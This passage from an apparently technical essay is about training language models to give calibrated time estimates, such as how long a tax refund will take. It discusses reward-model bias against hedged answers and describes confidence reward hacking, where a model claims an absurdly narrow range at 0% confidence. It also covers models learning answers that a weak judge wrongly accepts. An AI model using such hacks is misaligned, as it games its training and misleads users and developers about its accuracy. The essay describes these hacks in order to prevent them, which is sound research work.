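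*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. According to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reward models also score plain statements above emphatic ones, so they may score "17 days" above "definitely 17 days".

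There is evidence in the other direction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined pairs of answers about images, in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated the answers. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. An AI judge may favour cautious answers even though they are rated lower in other preference data, so a developer should measure the bias in its own data before correcting for it.

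None of these tests compared a single duration with a duration and a range. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, vague doubt like "I'm not entirely sure" lowered ratings, but ranges did not. Preference training might therefore remove "I'm not sure" but keep "one to three weeks". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests adding more examples of expressed uncertainty to the preference data. For durations, a developer could also tell raters, before they choose, when the refund came.

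### Ranges widened to be safe

Suppose the model gives a range and its confidence that the range is right, and training rewards only the calibration of that confidence. The model can then earn a perfect reward by saying "900 to 901 days" with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on real datasets of questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) removes the incentive by adding a point for a right answer to the Brier reward. If the answer is right with probability p and the model says so honestly, the average reward becomes

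p − p × (1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model gains by being right. With ranges, however, the easiest way to be right is to be vague. "Some time this century" would earn nearly full marks.

The interval score fixes this problem by penalising wide intervals. On day 21, "0 to 365 days" has an average score of about 372, much worse than the 218 for "2 to 129 days". The rubric gives both answers two points, so the developer has to make sure the interval score counts for more than the rubric.

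An extra penalty for width could make the ranges too narrow. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a model for data tables with a reward that combines an interval score with separate terms for width and coverage. If a developer simply doubled the width penalty in the interval score for 80% ranges, the best-scoring range would leave out 20% of outcomes at each end instead of 10%, and the model would learn to give 60% ranges labelled as 80%.

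### Caveats and reasoning that only look right

A model can also learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met. The share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, so a criterion such as "names the assumption and says how to check it" should be split into two.

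Even with a better judge, the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise than the original's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The criterion "names an assumption" in a duration rubric could have the same effect, with every answer mentioning reviews, holidays and missing forms.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) introduced a method that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, and it checks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A developer could also change the facts in the user's question. For example, if the user says that the tax office has confirmed there is no review, the answer should no longer include the caveat about a review.

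Rewarding outcomes has a similar problem. In the table of four forecasts, when the refund came in time, training made the reasoning behind "95%" more likely, even if that reasoning was "refunds always come within a month". Repeated training on the same few refunds would teach the model to argue for whatever happened in those cases. Turtel and colleagues limited this risk by using more questions than the 6,400 their training needed (200 steps of 32 questions). They did not reward the reasoning itself, so a sound argument and a lucky one received the same reward if they reached the same forecast.

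### From quick waits to slow ones

A developer will be tempted to train on waits that end quickly, such as kernels, hold times and parcels. Some of what the model learns may carry over to other waits. AlphaBet also improved on a second set of questions, FutureX, where its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. But both sets covered events from the same three months, and neither contained personal waits. A model trained on short waits might learn that a long silence can signal a slow case, or it might learn only that most waits are short. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of cases among the problems future work needs to solve.

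A fair test would train a model on waits that end quickly, then ask it about tax refunds and building permits that are still pending. The test should compare the untrained model with versions trained on outcomes, on the rubric and on both. It should also include a simple program that looks up published processing times, because Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

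With the invented refund figures, successful training should lower the average interval score on day 21 from 320, the score for giving everyone the routine range, to close to 218. Coverage should be near 80% on each day tested, and the model's typical figure should rise as the wait goes on. If coverage improved while the interval score got worse, the model would only have learned to widen its ranges. If the rubric score improved but the interval score didn't, the model would have learned the form of a good answer without learning how long refunds take.

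To test conduct, people who have not seen the rubric should compare answers from the trained and untrained models. Some should judge them when the user asks, and others after the refund has arrived. Training on the rubric has worked if both groups prefer the trained model's answers and those answers are no longer than the untrained model's. If only the first group prefers them, the model has learned to write answers that seem better at first but not once the outcome is known.
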